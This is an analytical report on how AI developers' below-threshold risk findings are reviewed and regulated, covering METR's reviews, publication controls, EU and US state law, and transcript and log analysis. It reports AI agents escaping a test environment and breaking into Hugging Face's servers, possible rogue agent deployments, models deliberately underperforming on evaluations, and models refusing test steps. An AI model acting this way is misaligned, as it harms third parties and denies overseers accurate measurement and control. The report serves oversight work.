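METR was more critical of Anthropic's February 2026 report on the risk that its models could automate research. Anthropic argued that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low because the model could not easily replace the company's entry-level researchers. Most of Anthropic's tests of this ability had saturated, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) explains why the survey was weak evidence.

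The survey's most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could be a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its harness and tools. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so an employee who put the chance at 45% would have given the same answer as one who put it at 1%. Anthropic also told employees, in the survey's title and introduction, that it would use their answers to help decide whether the model had reached a threshold.

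Five employees initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic asked them to clarify, but did not ask employees whose answers implied less risk. It then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. Following up only on the higher answers creates the same bias as when testers check only high scores for faults. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, but it had seen only summaries of the conversations.

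In the original version of its review, METR (2026) also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no. One of the five had never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. METR expected Anthropic to correct this.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, based partly on its own tests and partly on months of public use of Opus 4.6 without any credible report that it had automated a dangerous field of research. With only Anthropic's report, METR would probably have disagreed. It also objected to how Anthropic inferred the risk from the model's capability. It argued that showing a model cannot fully automate research does not rule out the danger, because AI could dramatically speed up research while humans still chose its direction.

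### What did deeper access change?

METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026, covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to unpublished information, including how they used AI agents in their own work. They also reported incidents in which agents misbehaved. In an embedded assessment, one METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic testing its monitoring systems.

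According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents inside the companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. But they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it running against a determined effort to shut it down. METR says its access let it set this limit on the risk without the caveats its earlier projects had needed.

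The report covered internal models, which a review tied to a product launch can miss. If a company uses a stronger model internally than the one it sells, a finding about the product is weak evidence about the risk inside the company. METR thinks assessments like this one could take place regularly instead of once per release. However, the report did not certify that any model was below a company's thresholds in biology or cybersecurity.

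In November 2026, deeper access led METR to question Anthropic's position on its "early warning threshold". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) draws on a private version of Anthropic's August report and extensive other unpublished data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

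In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) says she thinks Anthropic has already met its policy's threshold for dramatically accelerated progress, which the company had told investors it "may imminently meet". Anthropic meets the threshold if its models' capabilities are improving, or it expects them to improve, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and if AI is plausibly the cause. Cotra bases her view on METR's findings that capabilities at Anthropic improved about twice as fast between October 2025 and October 2026 as in the previous twelve months, and that AI was probably the main reason the faster pace had continued. She works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity and had not seen the redacted evidence.

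That comparison is not quite conclusive, because the policy refers to the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and the year before October 2025 may have been slower or faster than that. METR's reasons for crediting AI are also redacted, so readers cannot assess whether the definition's causal requirement was met.

### Who controls what reviewers publish?

Reviewers normally sign nondisclosure agreements to see this material, and the company then checks what they want to publish. OpenAI says it reviews and approves outside assessments to protect confidential information and ensure factual accuracy. One contract excerpt it has published defines confidential information to include the reviewer's own work and the terms of the agreement. Another requires reviewers to get written approval before they publish or disclose research from the work, and treats results from unreleased models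 as confidential.

The excerpts allow disclosures that a law or court order requires, but they don't mention voluntary warnings to a regulator. Read literally, they would require a reviewer who found that an unreleased model had crossed a threshold to get OpenAI's permission before telling a regulator, unless a law required or protected the disclosure.

METR has disclosed some of the changes that companies requested to its publications.

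| METR publication | Company's rights | What METR disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | Review and approval | Removed checklist details, some reasoning extracts and background on an interim report |
| gpt-oss, October 2025 | Review and approval | Removed one reference to a draft |
| Anthropic automated research, May 2026 | Veto and redaction | No redactions |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | Review and approval | No changes to conclusions or tone |
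| Anthropic misalignment, October 2026 | Veto and redaction | No redactions, minor changes of wording |
| Anthropic research acceleration, November 2026 | Redaction of non-public information | Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative |

In its review, METR originally compared the published gpt-oss paper with an earlier draft when discussing OpenAI's response to METR's request for clear criteria for High capability. OpenAI asked METR to remove the comparison because it considers drafts confidential. METR did so and says its conclusions stayed the same. The change may have been trivial, but it concerned the one urgent recommendation that OpenAI had not fully implemented, and readers can't find out what the draft said.

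METR (2026) warned readers not to treat its GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation as "robust formal oversight", because OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR had an understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential information, but it was informal. A favourable conclusion from a review on these terms is weaker evidence than it looks, because an unfavourable one might never have been published.

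The terms of outside review have improved in some respects. METR wrote in May 2026 that it wanted companies to give up the general right to veto a review and keep only the right to redact. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was still subject to a veto, and it was relatively brief and based solely on Anthropic's internal report. In the November assessment, which had the heaviest redactions, METR could also say whether its findings depended on the missing material. Deeper access gives reviewers better evidence, but the company is likely to want to keep more of that evidence from competitors.

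Money and access can also affect independence. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors and says payment never depends on the result. According to METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*, METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, but companies give it model access and tokens. Twelve of the fifteen evaluation reports listed there involved a partnership with a developer. The other three covered models from DeepSeek and Alibaba, two Chinese companies. Even an unpaid reviewer has some reason to avoid offending a developer if it needs early access to that developer's next model.

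### The dismissals at OpenAI

Reviewers also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. Chan (2026) reported in the Associated Press article *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, published on October 9, that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak wrote that the company told him he was dismissed for how he communicated with METR. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate an incident in which its AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job and that he received no further details.

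The three researchers accused OpenAI of putting its corporate interests before safety. In their letter to the company's safety oversight groups, they said that Balesni, who worked with other companies on keeping AI systems monitorable, had carefully removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. They feared that OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety, and they urged the company to keep its promise to let in outside safety monitors.

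OpenAI disputed their account and called the matter a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not specify what the three had shared or which policies it meant.

Without those details, outsiders can't tell which account is right. A company can have good reason to dismiss someone who leaks secrets, even to a reviewer it has invited. But other employees now know that a colleague lost his job, apparently over how he dealt with METR, and they may tell the next reviewer less. A company could reduce that risk by agreeing with the reviewer beforehand on what employees may share and putting it in writing for both sides.

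## What do regulators actually receive?

The European Union has the strongest legal powers to check how a developer tested its model, but unless it asks for more, it receives only a report that the developer writes. American states receive much less. The British and American government bodies that run their own tests on models need the developer's consent to do so.

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on general-purpose models "with systemic risk", which are roughly the most capable ones. Their developers must evaluate them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Most of the detail is in a voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025. Developers that sign the Code can show that they comply with the Act by following the Code. The Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google,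 Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai are not on the list.

### What a Model Report contains

Signatories send a Model Report on each model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these developers. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, Safety and Security Chapter*, set out what must be in it. Under Measure 7.3, the developer has to provide:

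- all results of evaluations that are relevant to understanding the model's systemic risks
- a description of how it ran the tests, which tasks it used, how it scored them and how it elicited the model
- comparisons with human baselines, where these apply, and between model versions and test settings
- at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, plus any transcripts that materially affected its understanding of a risk
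- a description of the access and resources that its own testers and any outside evaluators had.

The AI Office can ask for a larger number of random samples later.

This is more than most system cards contain. OpenAI chose to publish its decision to count refusals as correct answers on one biology test, but a signatory has to explain such a decision to the AI Office. Under Measure 7.2, signatories must also give a detailed justification for judging the risks acceptable and describe the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. Stein-Perlman complained in 2025 that companies did not say what result would have changed their minds, and a signatory that answered Measure 7.2 well would come close to doing so.

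The developer still makes several choices that can change a verdict. It decides which evaluations are relevant and draws the random samples itself. "All results" should include every completed run, but Measure 7.3 doesn't explicitly require a count of runs or a list of discarded runs. A developer could describe an early run with a high score as debugging and leave it out. Five samples can show the AI Office what a task looked like and how the developer scored it, but they often won't include a rare success.

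The AI Office also gets no time to read the report before the release, because the developer only has to provide it by the time it places the model on the market. If the AI Office thinks the developer is acting in good faith, the developer can send the report up to 15 business days later, as long as it sends an interim version without delay. The interim version must include the justification for going ahead and any material changes in the wider risk landscape, but it doesn't have to include test results, methods or samples. So the AI Office may have only the developer's argument for about three weeks after the model goes on sale. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 eleven weeks after GPT-6 Astra, so three weeks can be about a quarter of a model's time as the company's newest.

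The AI Office receives the Model Report unredacted, except where national security laws require redactions. Developers may not redact it to protect commercial secrets. The public gets only a summary, and only where publishing one is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

Developers must update the report when something materially undermines their justification. The Code's examples include further training, new tools, a larger computing budget and better testing methods. For a developer's most capable models, an update is normally due at least every six months. If harnesses have improved greatly since a below-threshold finding was made a year ago, the developer should therefore have reviewed it.

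Some records stay with the developer until the AI Office asks for them. Under Measure 10.1, a signatory keeps a detailed description of its evaluations, including results and strategies, for at least ten years after release. It also keeps track of the key decisions in its risk assessment, which might include a decision to drop a stronger harness if the company regards that decision as key. The Code does not explicitly require developers to keep every transcript, although a developer that deleted them could not supply more samples on request.

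### How hard must a developer test?

On paper, the Code sets a high standard for elicitation. Appendix 3.2 requires "at least a state-of-the-art level" of elicitation, with techniques that minimise the risk of under-elicitation and of a model deliberately underperforming. It suggests the techniques that change scores most, which are more test-time compute, better harnesses and tools, fine-tuning and prompt engineering. At a minimum, developers must match the elicitation abilities of people who might misuse the model. They must also match the conditions in which they expect the model to be used, including its harness and tools.

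The strictness of the misuse requirement depends on the adversary, which the developer chooses when it writes its risk scenarios. But some tests would be too weak even if the developer chose a modest adversary. AISI's runs cost so little that a developer would struggle to defend a cap of 10 million tokens by arguing that criminals could not afford more.

For AI self-improvement, the requirement about conditions of use matters more. It covers integrations the developer plans or is considering for the model, so a company that intends to automate its own research should arguably test the model in a similar setup.

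Under Appendix 3.4, testers need relevant expertise, enough computing power for long runs and re-runs, and engineers who can find the software bugs and refusals that lower scores. They should also have suitable access, which can include a helpful-only model and its written reasoning. As a guide, giving them at least 20 business days is appropriate for most risks and methods.

SecureBio had about 15 business days from getting access to GPT-6.2 Astra to delivering its final report. If OpenAI counts SecureBio as one of the Code's outside evaluators, that is a quarter less than the Code's guide figure. The guide figure is only an example, and an experienced team reusing its own tests may need less time. METR's evaluations can be shorter still.

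Appendix 3.5 requires independent outsiders to evaluate the model in addition to the developer's own tests, with two exceptions. The first is for models that are "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier model. The second is for developers that searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and still failed to appoint anyone qualified. In that case, the developer must treat the missing evaluation as extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The second exception is sensible because qualified testers are scarce, but the developer decides how much the uncertainty counts.

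Under the Code, an evaluator is independent if it has no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer and reaches its conclusions free from the developer's control. A single fee probably doesn't create dependence, but an evaluator that earned most of its income from one developer would be harder to call independent.

The Model Report must include any available reports from these evaluators, as far as existing confidentiality obligations allow. The approval clause in OpenAI's contracts with reviewers could be such an obligation, though OpenAI could waive it because it protects OpenAI. Under the Code, the developer can also arrange for evaluators to tell the AI Office directly what access and resources they had.

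Measure 3.5 provides for more outside testing after release. Signatories give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, its written reasoning if available, and the matching version with the fewest safeguards. Developers normally cannot delay these evaluators' publications by more than 30 business days, but they still set the criteria for choosing the evaluators and must publish those criteria.

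#### The safety margin

Under Measure 4.1, signatories define measurable tiers of risk, which work much like capability thresholds. At least one tier must be higher than the model has reached. Every signatory therefore makes some kind of below-threshold finding for every model on the four kinds of risk that the Code specifies: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation.

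When applying the tiers, the developer must add a safety margin that accounts for uncertainties, including under-elicitation and the accuracy of similar past assessments. The Code doesn't specify how large the margin must be.

OpenAI's biology tests for GPT-6 Astra show how much the size of the margin could matter. If OpenAI had treated any score within 15% of a cut-off as a crossing, the effective cut-off on the AAV test would have fallen from 0.600 to 0.51, and Astra's 0.528 would have passed it. On the coronavirus test, the cut-off would have fallen from 0.75 to about 0.64, still far above Astra's 0.45. A 10% margin would have changed neither result. Before a regulator can object that a margin looks too small, it needs some idea of how far better elicitation would have raised the score.

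### A second line that the developer measures itself

The "similarly safe or safer" exemption is meant to save developers from repeating a full assessment on models that add no new risk. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, gives the example of a company that trains Opus, Sonnet and Haiku together. Once the company has shown that Opus is safe and has put similar safeguards on the two smaller, weaker models, it has little specific work left to do for them.

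To use the exemption, a developer compares the new model with a safe reference model. The reference must have gone through the full assessment, with the AI Office receiving its Model Report, or have been on the market before the Code's publication. There must also be no other reasonable grounds for thinking its risks unacceptable. The new model then has to meet three conditions:

- The developer foresees no materially different way for it to cause harm.
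- It scores no higher than the reference, within a negligible margin of error, on relevant lightweight benchmarks. The developer may disregard small gains that do not materially raise the risk.
- No known difference between the models, for example in their architecture, tools or safeguards, could foreseeably raise the risk materially.

A model that qualifies for a given risk needs no outside evaluators for that risk, before or after release. If it qualifies for every risk, its developer can also skip the six-monthly updates and the public summary.

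The benchmarks thus create another threshold for a model to stay below, and the developer again chooses, runs and scores the tests. Formally, the Code's elicitation standard also applies to these benchmarks. But testing both models equally badly can hide the difference between them if the newer one gains more from a bigger token budget, as AISI found. Suppose both models score 40 with a small budget, but with a large one the reference model scores 48 and the new model 58. The small-budget test would make them look equally capable, even though it used the same settings for both.

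Random variation can also make a better model score no higher than the reference. Suppose the new model's true average is 2 points higher than the reference's on every benchmark, and each model's score varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 4. If the developer runs each model once, the new model will score no higher than the reference 36% of the time on a single benchmark, 5% of the time on all of three benchmarks, and 0.6% of the time on all of five. The condition provides real protection because it covers every relevant benchmark, but how much depends on how many benchmarks the developer considers relevant.

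Samwald and colleagues include some safeguards against this. Developers must add a wide enough margin for measurement error and explain in the Model Report why the model qualifies. If the reference later no longer qualifies as safe, the developer has six months to find another reference or complete the work it skipped.

### What can the Commission demand?

The Commission has had powers to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. They matter most where the developer's own report leaves something out.

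Article 91 of the Act, as published on the European Commission's *Article 91* page, allows the Commission to request the documentation that the Act requires developers to draw up, "or any additional information" necessary to assess compliance. Complete transcripts, records of abandoned runs and messages about which harness to use could all qualify, provided the Commission can explain why it needs them. A developer that replies with incorrect, incomplete or misleading information risks a fine. Leaving inconvenient runs off a list would therefore be far riskier in a reply to a formal request than in a system card.

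Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model itself or through independent experts. The European Commission's *Article 92* page gives two grounds: the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient to assess compliance, or the AI Office wants to investigate systemic risks at EU level. In the second case, the AI Office does not have to suspect the developer of breaking any rule. A warning from the Act's scientific panel is the most obvious trigger.

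The practical rules for such evaluations are in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which entered into force on August 10, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. They are broad. The Commission can ask for:

- access through the developer's programming interface or its internal systems
- the source code and the model's weights
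- the infrastructure that hosts the model
- the ability to inspect and modify the system's state while using the model.

Evaluators can be given as much access as the company's employees have, and the developer must not impose constraints that materially impede an appropriate evaluation. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do, since a developer could use those logs to learn the regulator's tests and prepare its next model for them. When choosing experts, the Commission must consider any contracts they have had with a developer over at least the previous 12 months, which could make it harder to appoint evaluators that work closely with the companies.

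Article 93 covers remedies. A recital to the Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, lists measures to reduce systemic risks, as well as restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model. In urgent cases, the Commission can act on an initial finding that a developer has broken the Act, before it opens formal proceedings, and can keep a model off the market.

The European Commission's *Article 101* page gives the maximum fine as 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage is higher when turnover exceeds €500 million. The fine applies to breaching the Act, giving misleading answers or none, refusing access, and ignoring measures under Article 93.

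For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine of three per cent is €600 million, or about 11 days' revenue. If under-eliciting a model saved that developer an expected €200 million, even the maximum fine would deter it only if the chance of being fined were above one in three. Losing access to the European market would cost much more, so the power to withdraw a model is probably the stronger threat.

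#### Are unreleased models covered?

The law is somewhat unclear on models that a company uses only internally. 虎嗅网's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, notes that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models in research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. On that reading, the duties to document, test and report might not apply to a powerful model that its developer never intends to sell. Such a case is plausible, since OpenAI's agents were in a test environment when they escaped and broke into Hugging Face's servers.

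Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, says the Commission can evaluate models before release. Developers must also notify the Commission when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, and the Code commits signatories to assessing risks throughout a model's life. The gap in what regulators receive therefore looks widest for a company that has not signed the Code and has not released its strongest model. The AI Office would learn little about that model from a below-threshold finding about the product the company sells.

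### What has the Commission done so far?

The EU's AI Office has mostly asked questions. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* page calls "technical compliance dialogues" the AI Office's first tool of choice, with formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough. These talks began in 2025 and take place in private, so outsiders cannot tell whether the AI Office has ever persuaded a developer to redo a weak test.

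The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, three weeks after it gained its powers. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that they were titled "Simple request for information" and that developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, described their subjects in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The main subject was how developers protect their models from theft. The Commission also asked how much access developers give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor models after release.

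Virkkunen did not name the recipients. She said the Commission had not sent the safety questions to some developers because it had already been in close contact with them. More than 30 companies received separate questions about copyright. If a developer ignores a request, the Commission can send another, after which the company can face a fine.

The question about outside evaluators bears directly on below-threshold findings. But Virkkunen's list of subjects did not cover the developer's own testing, including its harnesses, budgets, scoring rules and discarded runs.

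In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more detail about their recent safety incidents. Its questions covered the number of incidents, where they affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment and safety practices (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

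Events outside the testing process have prompted much of this activity. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who steered the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post. But nobody outside the company notices an under-elicited test until someone gets a much better score, so a regulator that reacts to incidents may never look at it. The AI Office has opened a whistleblower channel, which could reveal such cases.

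Uuk also describes an open letter to EU leaders from three AI policy groups (The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain), two members of the European Parliament and several researchers. They objected that the most demanding obligations rest on developers' own declarations. They wanted the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and evaluation results, and to follow up its information requests with evaluations, removals from the market and fines. The Commission does not appear to have publicly used any of these three measures against a developer of general-purpose models.

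In October the Commission published draft rules on access to evidence, business secrets and time limits for fines. Rijo (2026) explains in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* that they concern AI systems under the AI Office's direct supervision, such as a chatbot from the company that built the underlying model, or AI features inside a very large online platform. They do not introduce new rules on testing models. Consultation closed on November 9. The July regulation already contains the equivalent procedures for general-purpose models.

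### Developers that have not signed the Code

A company that refuses to sign, as Meta has so far, is still bound by the Act. It must evaluate its models by state-of-the-art methods and show in some other way that it complies. The European Commission tells such developers to submit a report on how they intend to do so. Annex XI of the Act also requires them to keep a detailed description of their evaluation strategies and results, which the AI Office can request.

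Companies that have not signed the Code have not committed to its specific requirements, such as five random samples per evaluation, a safety margin for under-elicitation or 20 business days for testers. The Commission would have to ask them for comparable material case by case. According to Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General Purpose AI Obligations*, these companies may receive more requests for information and more demands for access to their models than signatories. Refusing to sign could therefore bring a developer closer scrutiny, if the AI Office has enough staff to carry it out.

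### What do American states receive?

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish far more than they send to regulators. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later rounds of training, according to 虎嗅网. A developer that builds an equally capable model with less computing can fall outside the law. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the most extensive duties.

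A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it sets and assesses thresholds for catastrophic risk. When it releases a new model, it publishes summaries of its risk assessments and their results, and says how much outside evaluators were involved. It may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but it must describe and justify the redactions and keep the unredacted version for five years.

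The developer also sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. The summary is due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets. California can therefore learn about models that never reach the market, the area where European law is least clear. But under this duty the state receives only a summary of the assessment, without samples or transcripts from the tests, and the law contains no standard for elicitation.

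SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for statements that are reasonable and made in good faith. A developer that hid a high score and announced that its model was safe could break this rule, but one that stopped testing early and honestly believed its low score probably would not. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is small compared with the cost of delaying a major model. Whistleblower protections may be more effective than these fines, since employees are most likely to know about a hidden evaluation run.

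New York's amended RAISE Act closely follows SB 53 and takes effect in January 2027. It creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services and gives developers 72 hours to report safety incidents. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have required developers to keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat their tests, which SB 53 does not require.

Illinois has gone further with SB 315, its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. According to 虎嗅网, the main disclosures are tied to deployment, but internal-use risk assessments and an annual outside audit give the state some indirect control over development.

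The audit's value depends on what the auditor checks. An auditor who asks only whether the company followed its own framework might approve a weak test that the framework allowed. One who reads transcripts and asks what the testers tried and dropped could find under-elicitation. Even a good audit will often come late. At the pace OpenAI kept between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2, a yearly audit would cover four or five past releases.

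### Government testers

In the United States, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation relies on agreements with developers to test models before release. In August 2024, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give it access to major new models before and after release. In September 2026 the US government reportedly asked to test models first. Developers may find it hard to refuse a government that is also a large customer, but a request gives officials no legal power to require a particular version, a longer testing period or a helpful-only model.

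The UK's AISI also relies on developers' consent and has no legal power to demand a model. But it probably knows more about some models' cyber abilities than any regulator, because it runs its own tests. A developer cannot lower AISI's results by picking a weaker harness or a smaller budget.

A developer can affect what AISI finds by offering access late, providing only the version of the model with safeguards, or declining to take part. AISI's own tests cannot show how the developer reached a below-threshold finding, so AISI would need the developer's records to learn that. If AISI disagrees with the finding, it can tell the developer, ministers or the public, but it cannot stop the release.

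The table compares these arrangements. "By right" means that the authority has a legal power or the developer has a legal duty. "Under the Code" means that the developer promised the material by signing it.

| Authority | Conclusions | Methods | Samples | Developer's full logs | Access to the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office, developers that signed the Code | Under the Code | Under the Code | Under the Code: at least five per relevant test, more on request | By right, if necessary to assess compliance | By right, on the grounds in Article 92 |
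| EU AI Office, other developers | By right, on request | By right, on request | By right, if necessary to assess compliance | By right, if necessary to assess compliance | By right, on the grounds in Article 92 |
| California | By right, as summaries | By right, in general terms | No routine right | No routine right | No routine right |
| New York, from January 2027 | By right, as summaries | By right, in general terms | No routine right | No routine right | No routine right |
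| Illinois | By right, through disclosures | Depends on the annual audit | Depends on the annual audit | Depends on the annual audit | Depends on the annual audit |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | By consent | By consent | By consent | By consent | By consent |
| UK AI Security Institute | By consent | By consent | By consent | By consent | By consent |

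## Could a regulator check a finding from raw data and logs?

The AI Office can demand almost any record a developer keeps, but it has to know what to ask for. Test software automatically keeps logs, which can show broken tools, refusals, tight budgets and grading errors, but not how well the model would have done in a better harness.

### Scores for every task

The simplest record is the result of each attempt at each task. With it, a regulator can recalculate the headline score, switch from pass@1 to pass@k, and see whether the developer left any tasks out. This record is little more than a table of passes and failures, so it contains no hazardous instructions and few trade secrets.

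It also helps a regulator find faulty tasks. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) examined τ-Bench Airline, a test in which a model acts as an airline's customer-service agent. They started with tasks that nearly every model failed, especially those on which stronger models did worse than weaker ones. That pattern is suspicious because a stronger model should not usually do worse on a sound task.

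The researchers had AI systems screen the logs, checked each task by hand, and found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. Some official answers contradicted the airline's policy, some instructions were ambiguous, and some tasks had database or grading errors. On average, the 13 models had solved 20.8% of the tasks in all five attempts. Without the faulty tasks, the average was 40.0%. The models had therefore reliably solved about 10 of the 25 sound tasks and almost none of the faulty ones.

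The table of results could only help a regulator decide where to look, because a failure looks the same in it whether the model lacked the ability or the answer key was wrong.

### Transcripts

Transcripts often show why a model failed. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) describes hacking challenges on which models did unexpectedly badly. Reading some of the low-scoring transcripts showed that the agent had declined important steps as "too dangerous" or had stopped halfway. Searching for words such as "sorry" found a few of these cases but missed others, because models refused in many different ways. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) cites an AISI review of 6,390 transcripts, which found that on roughly 30% of tasks a model had submitted a refusal as its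 answer, which a grader would have marked simply as wrong.

A regulator checking a below-threshold finding should mostly read the failed attempts, because a wrongly credited success can only raise the score. Dubois and colleagues suggest looking at attempts that hit a token limit or narrowly failed, and at models that solved hard tasks but failed easy ones.

Transcripts are less useful if the model was underperforming on purpose. OpenAI's o3 once revealed this by writing in its reasoning that it should answer physics questions incorrectly. But GPT-6 Astra could underperform without detection, so a transcript that looks honest doesn't prove that the model was trying its best.

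Transcripts from biology tests may contain instructions for making a weapon, so a regulator that stored thousands of them would be a target for theft. Kirgis and colleagues propose redaction and controlled access for independent evaluators. Redaction alone is risky because the developer would choose what to remove, and the passage that shows a tool failing may also be the hazardous one. A secure reading room avoids this problem by letting officials with security clearance read the full transcripts and take away only their notes.

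### How many transcripts are enough?

Suppose 10% of a test's transcripts contain a fault, such as a broken tool or a refusal scored as inability. Signatories of the EU Code initially send as few as five random samples per test. The chance that all five are free of the fault is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so the regulator has a 41% chance of seeing it at least once. In general, if f is the share of faulty transcripts and n is the number of samples:

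chance of seeing the fault = 1 − (1 − f)^n

For a 95% chance, the regulator needs 29 samples. It needs more if its readers sometimes overlook the fault.

| Share of transcripts with the fault | Chance that five samples include one | Samples for a 95% chance, if readers notice every fault | Samples for a 95% chance, if readers miss half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 76% | 11 | 23 |
| 10% | 41% | 29 | 59 |
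| 5% | 23% | 59 | 119 |
| 1% | 5% | 299 | 598 |

The number of samples a regulator needs also depends on how close the score was to the cut-off. Suppose a model solved 45% of tasks and the cut-off was 50%. Faults could have changed the verdict only if they caused at least 5 of every 55 failures. If a regulator reads 32 randomly chosen failures and finds no faults, it can be 95% confident that faults caused a smaller share than that. The regulator would need to read only nine failures if the model had scored 30%, but 152 if it had scored 49%. The calculation covers only faults that a careful reader would notice.

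A fault often affects every attempt at a task, so a regulator can usually find more faults by reading one transcript from each task than by reading the same number drawn at random. Suppose a test has 40 tasks with ten attempts each, and a missing tool ruins every attempt at four of them. One transcript from each task would cover all four ruined tasks, while 40 drawn at random from the whole set would cover fewer than three on average.

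The developer should not draw the sample of transcripts unless someone else can verify the draw. If 10% of transcripts are faulty, a developer that drew three random sets of five would have a 93% chance of getting at least one set without faults, and could then send only that one. It would be better for the developer to first give the regulator a numbered list of all its transcripts with a digital fingerprint of each, a short code calculated from the file that changes if anyone edits it. The regulator then picks numbers at random and checks that the files it receives match their fingerprints.

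Even a small sample can be a lot to read. According to Mohl and colleagues, some evaluations use 100 million to 1 billion tokens per task. Even if 90% of the lower figure is the model rereading earlier text, a person would need about 500 hours to read the rest. Regulators will therefore need scanners, programs (often AI models) that search transcripts for particular faults.

Mohl and colleagues tested two AI models as scanners of transcripts. GPT-5.4 found an estimated 93% of the cases in which a task was vulnerable to guessing. It found 74% of the cases involving broken tools, which matter more for a below-threshold finding, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 17%. These two estimates rest on only ten confirmed cases. Only about 16% of the transcripts that GPT-5.4 flagged for broken tools had a real problem, so people still have to check what a scanner flags. Newer models would probably do better,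 and Mohl and colleagues did not try to maximize the performance of these two.

Some of the false alarms came from misunderstanding the test. On one benchmark, GPT-5.4 reported missing software packages as a fault, but installing them was part of the task. Inexperienced officials could make the same mistake, so they would need the test's documentation and a chance to question the people who ran it. Governments have some expertise in these tests, since staff from AISI and its American counterpart helped write the guide by Dubois and colleagues.

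### Harness code, settings and budgets

With the harness code, a regulator can see which tools, prompts and limits the model had and compare them with those in the developer's products. If the developer sells a coding agent that summarizes its work when its context window fills up, but the test harness lacks this feature, the developer should explain why it tested the model with a weaker set-up than customers get.

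The regulator also needs the grading program, because grading errors are not always visible in a transcript. CORE-Bench, which tests whether models can reproduce scientific results, marked "light blue" wrong where the key had "blue". According to Kirgis and colleagues, overly strict grading on this benchmark led to a 17% underestimate of Claude Opus 4.5, and a scoring bug in METR's tasks led to a 16% underestimate of Claude Sonnet 4.5. A regulator that has the grading program and the model's saved answers can correct such errors, or count refusals differently, without running the model again.

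Errors in a harness can also raise scores. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports that a harness in τ-Bench's official code included real test examples in its prompt. The researchers discovered this from the logs after finishing their evaluations.

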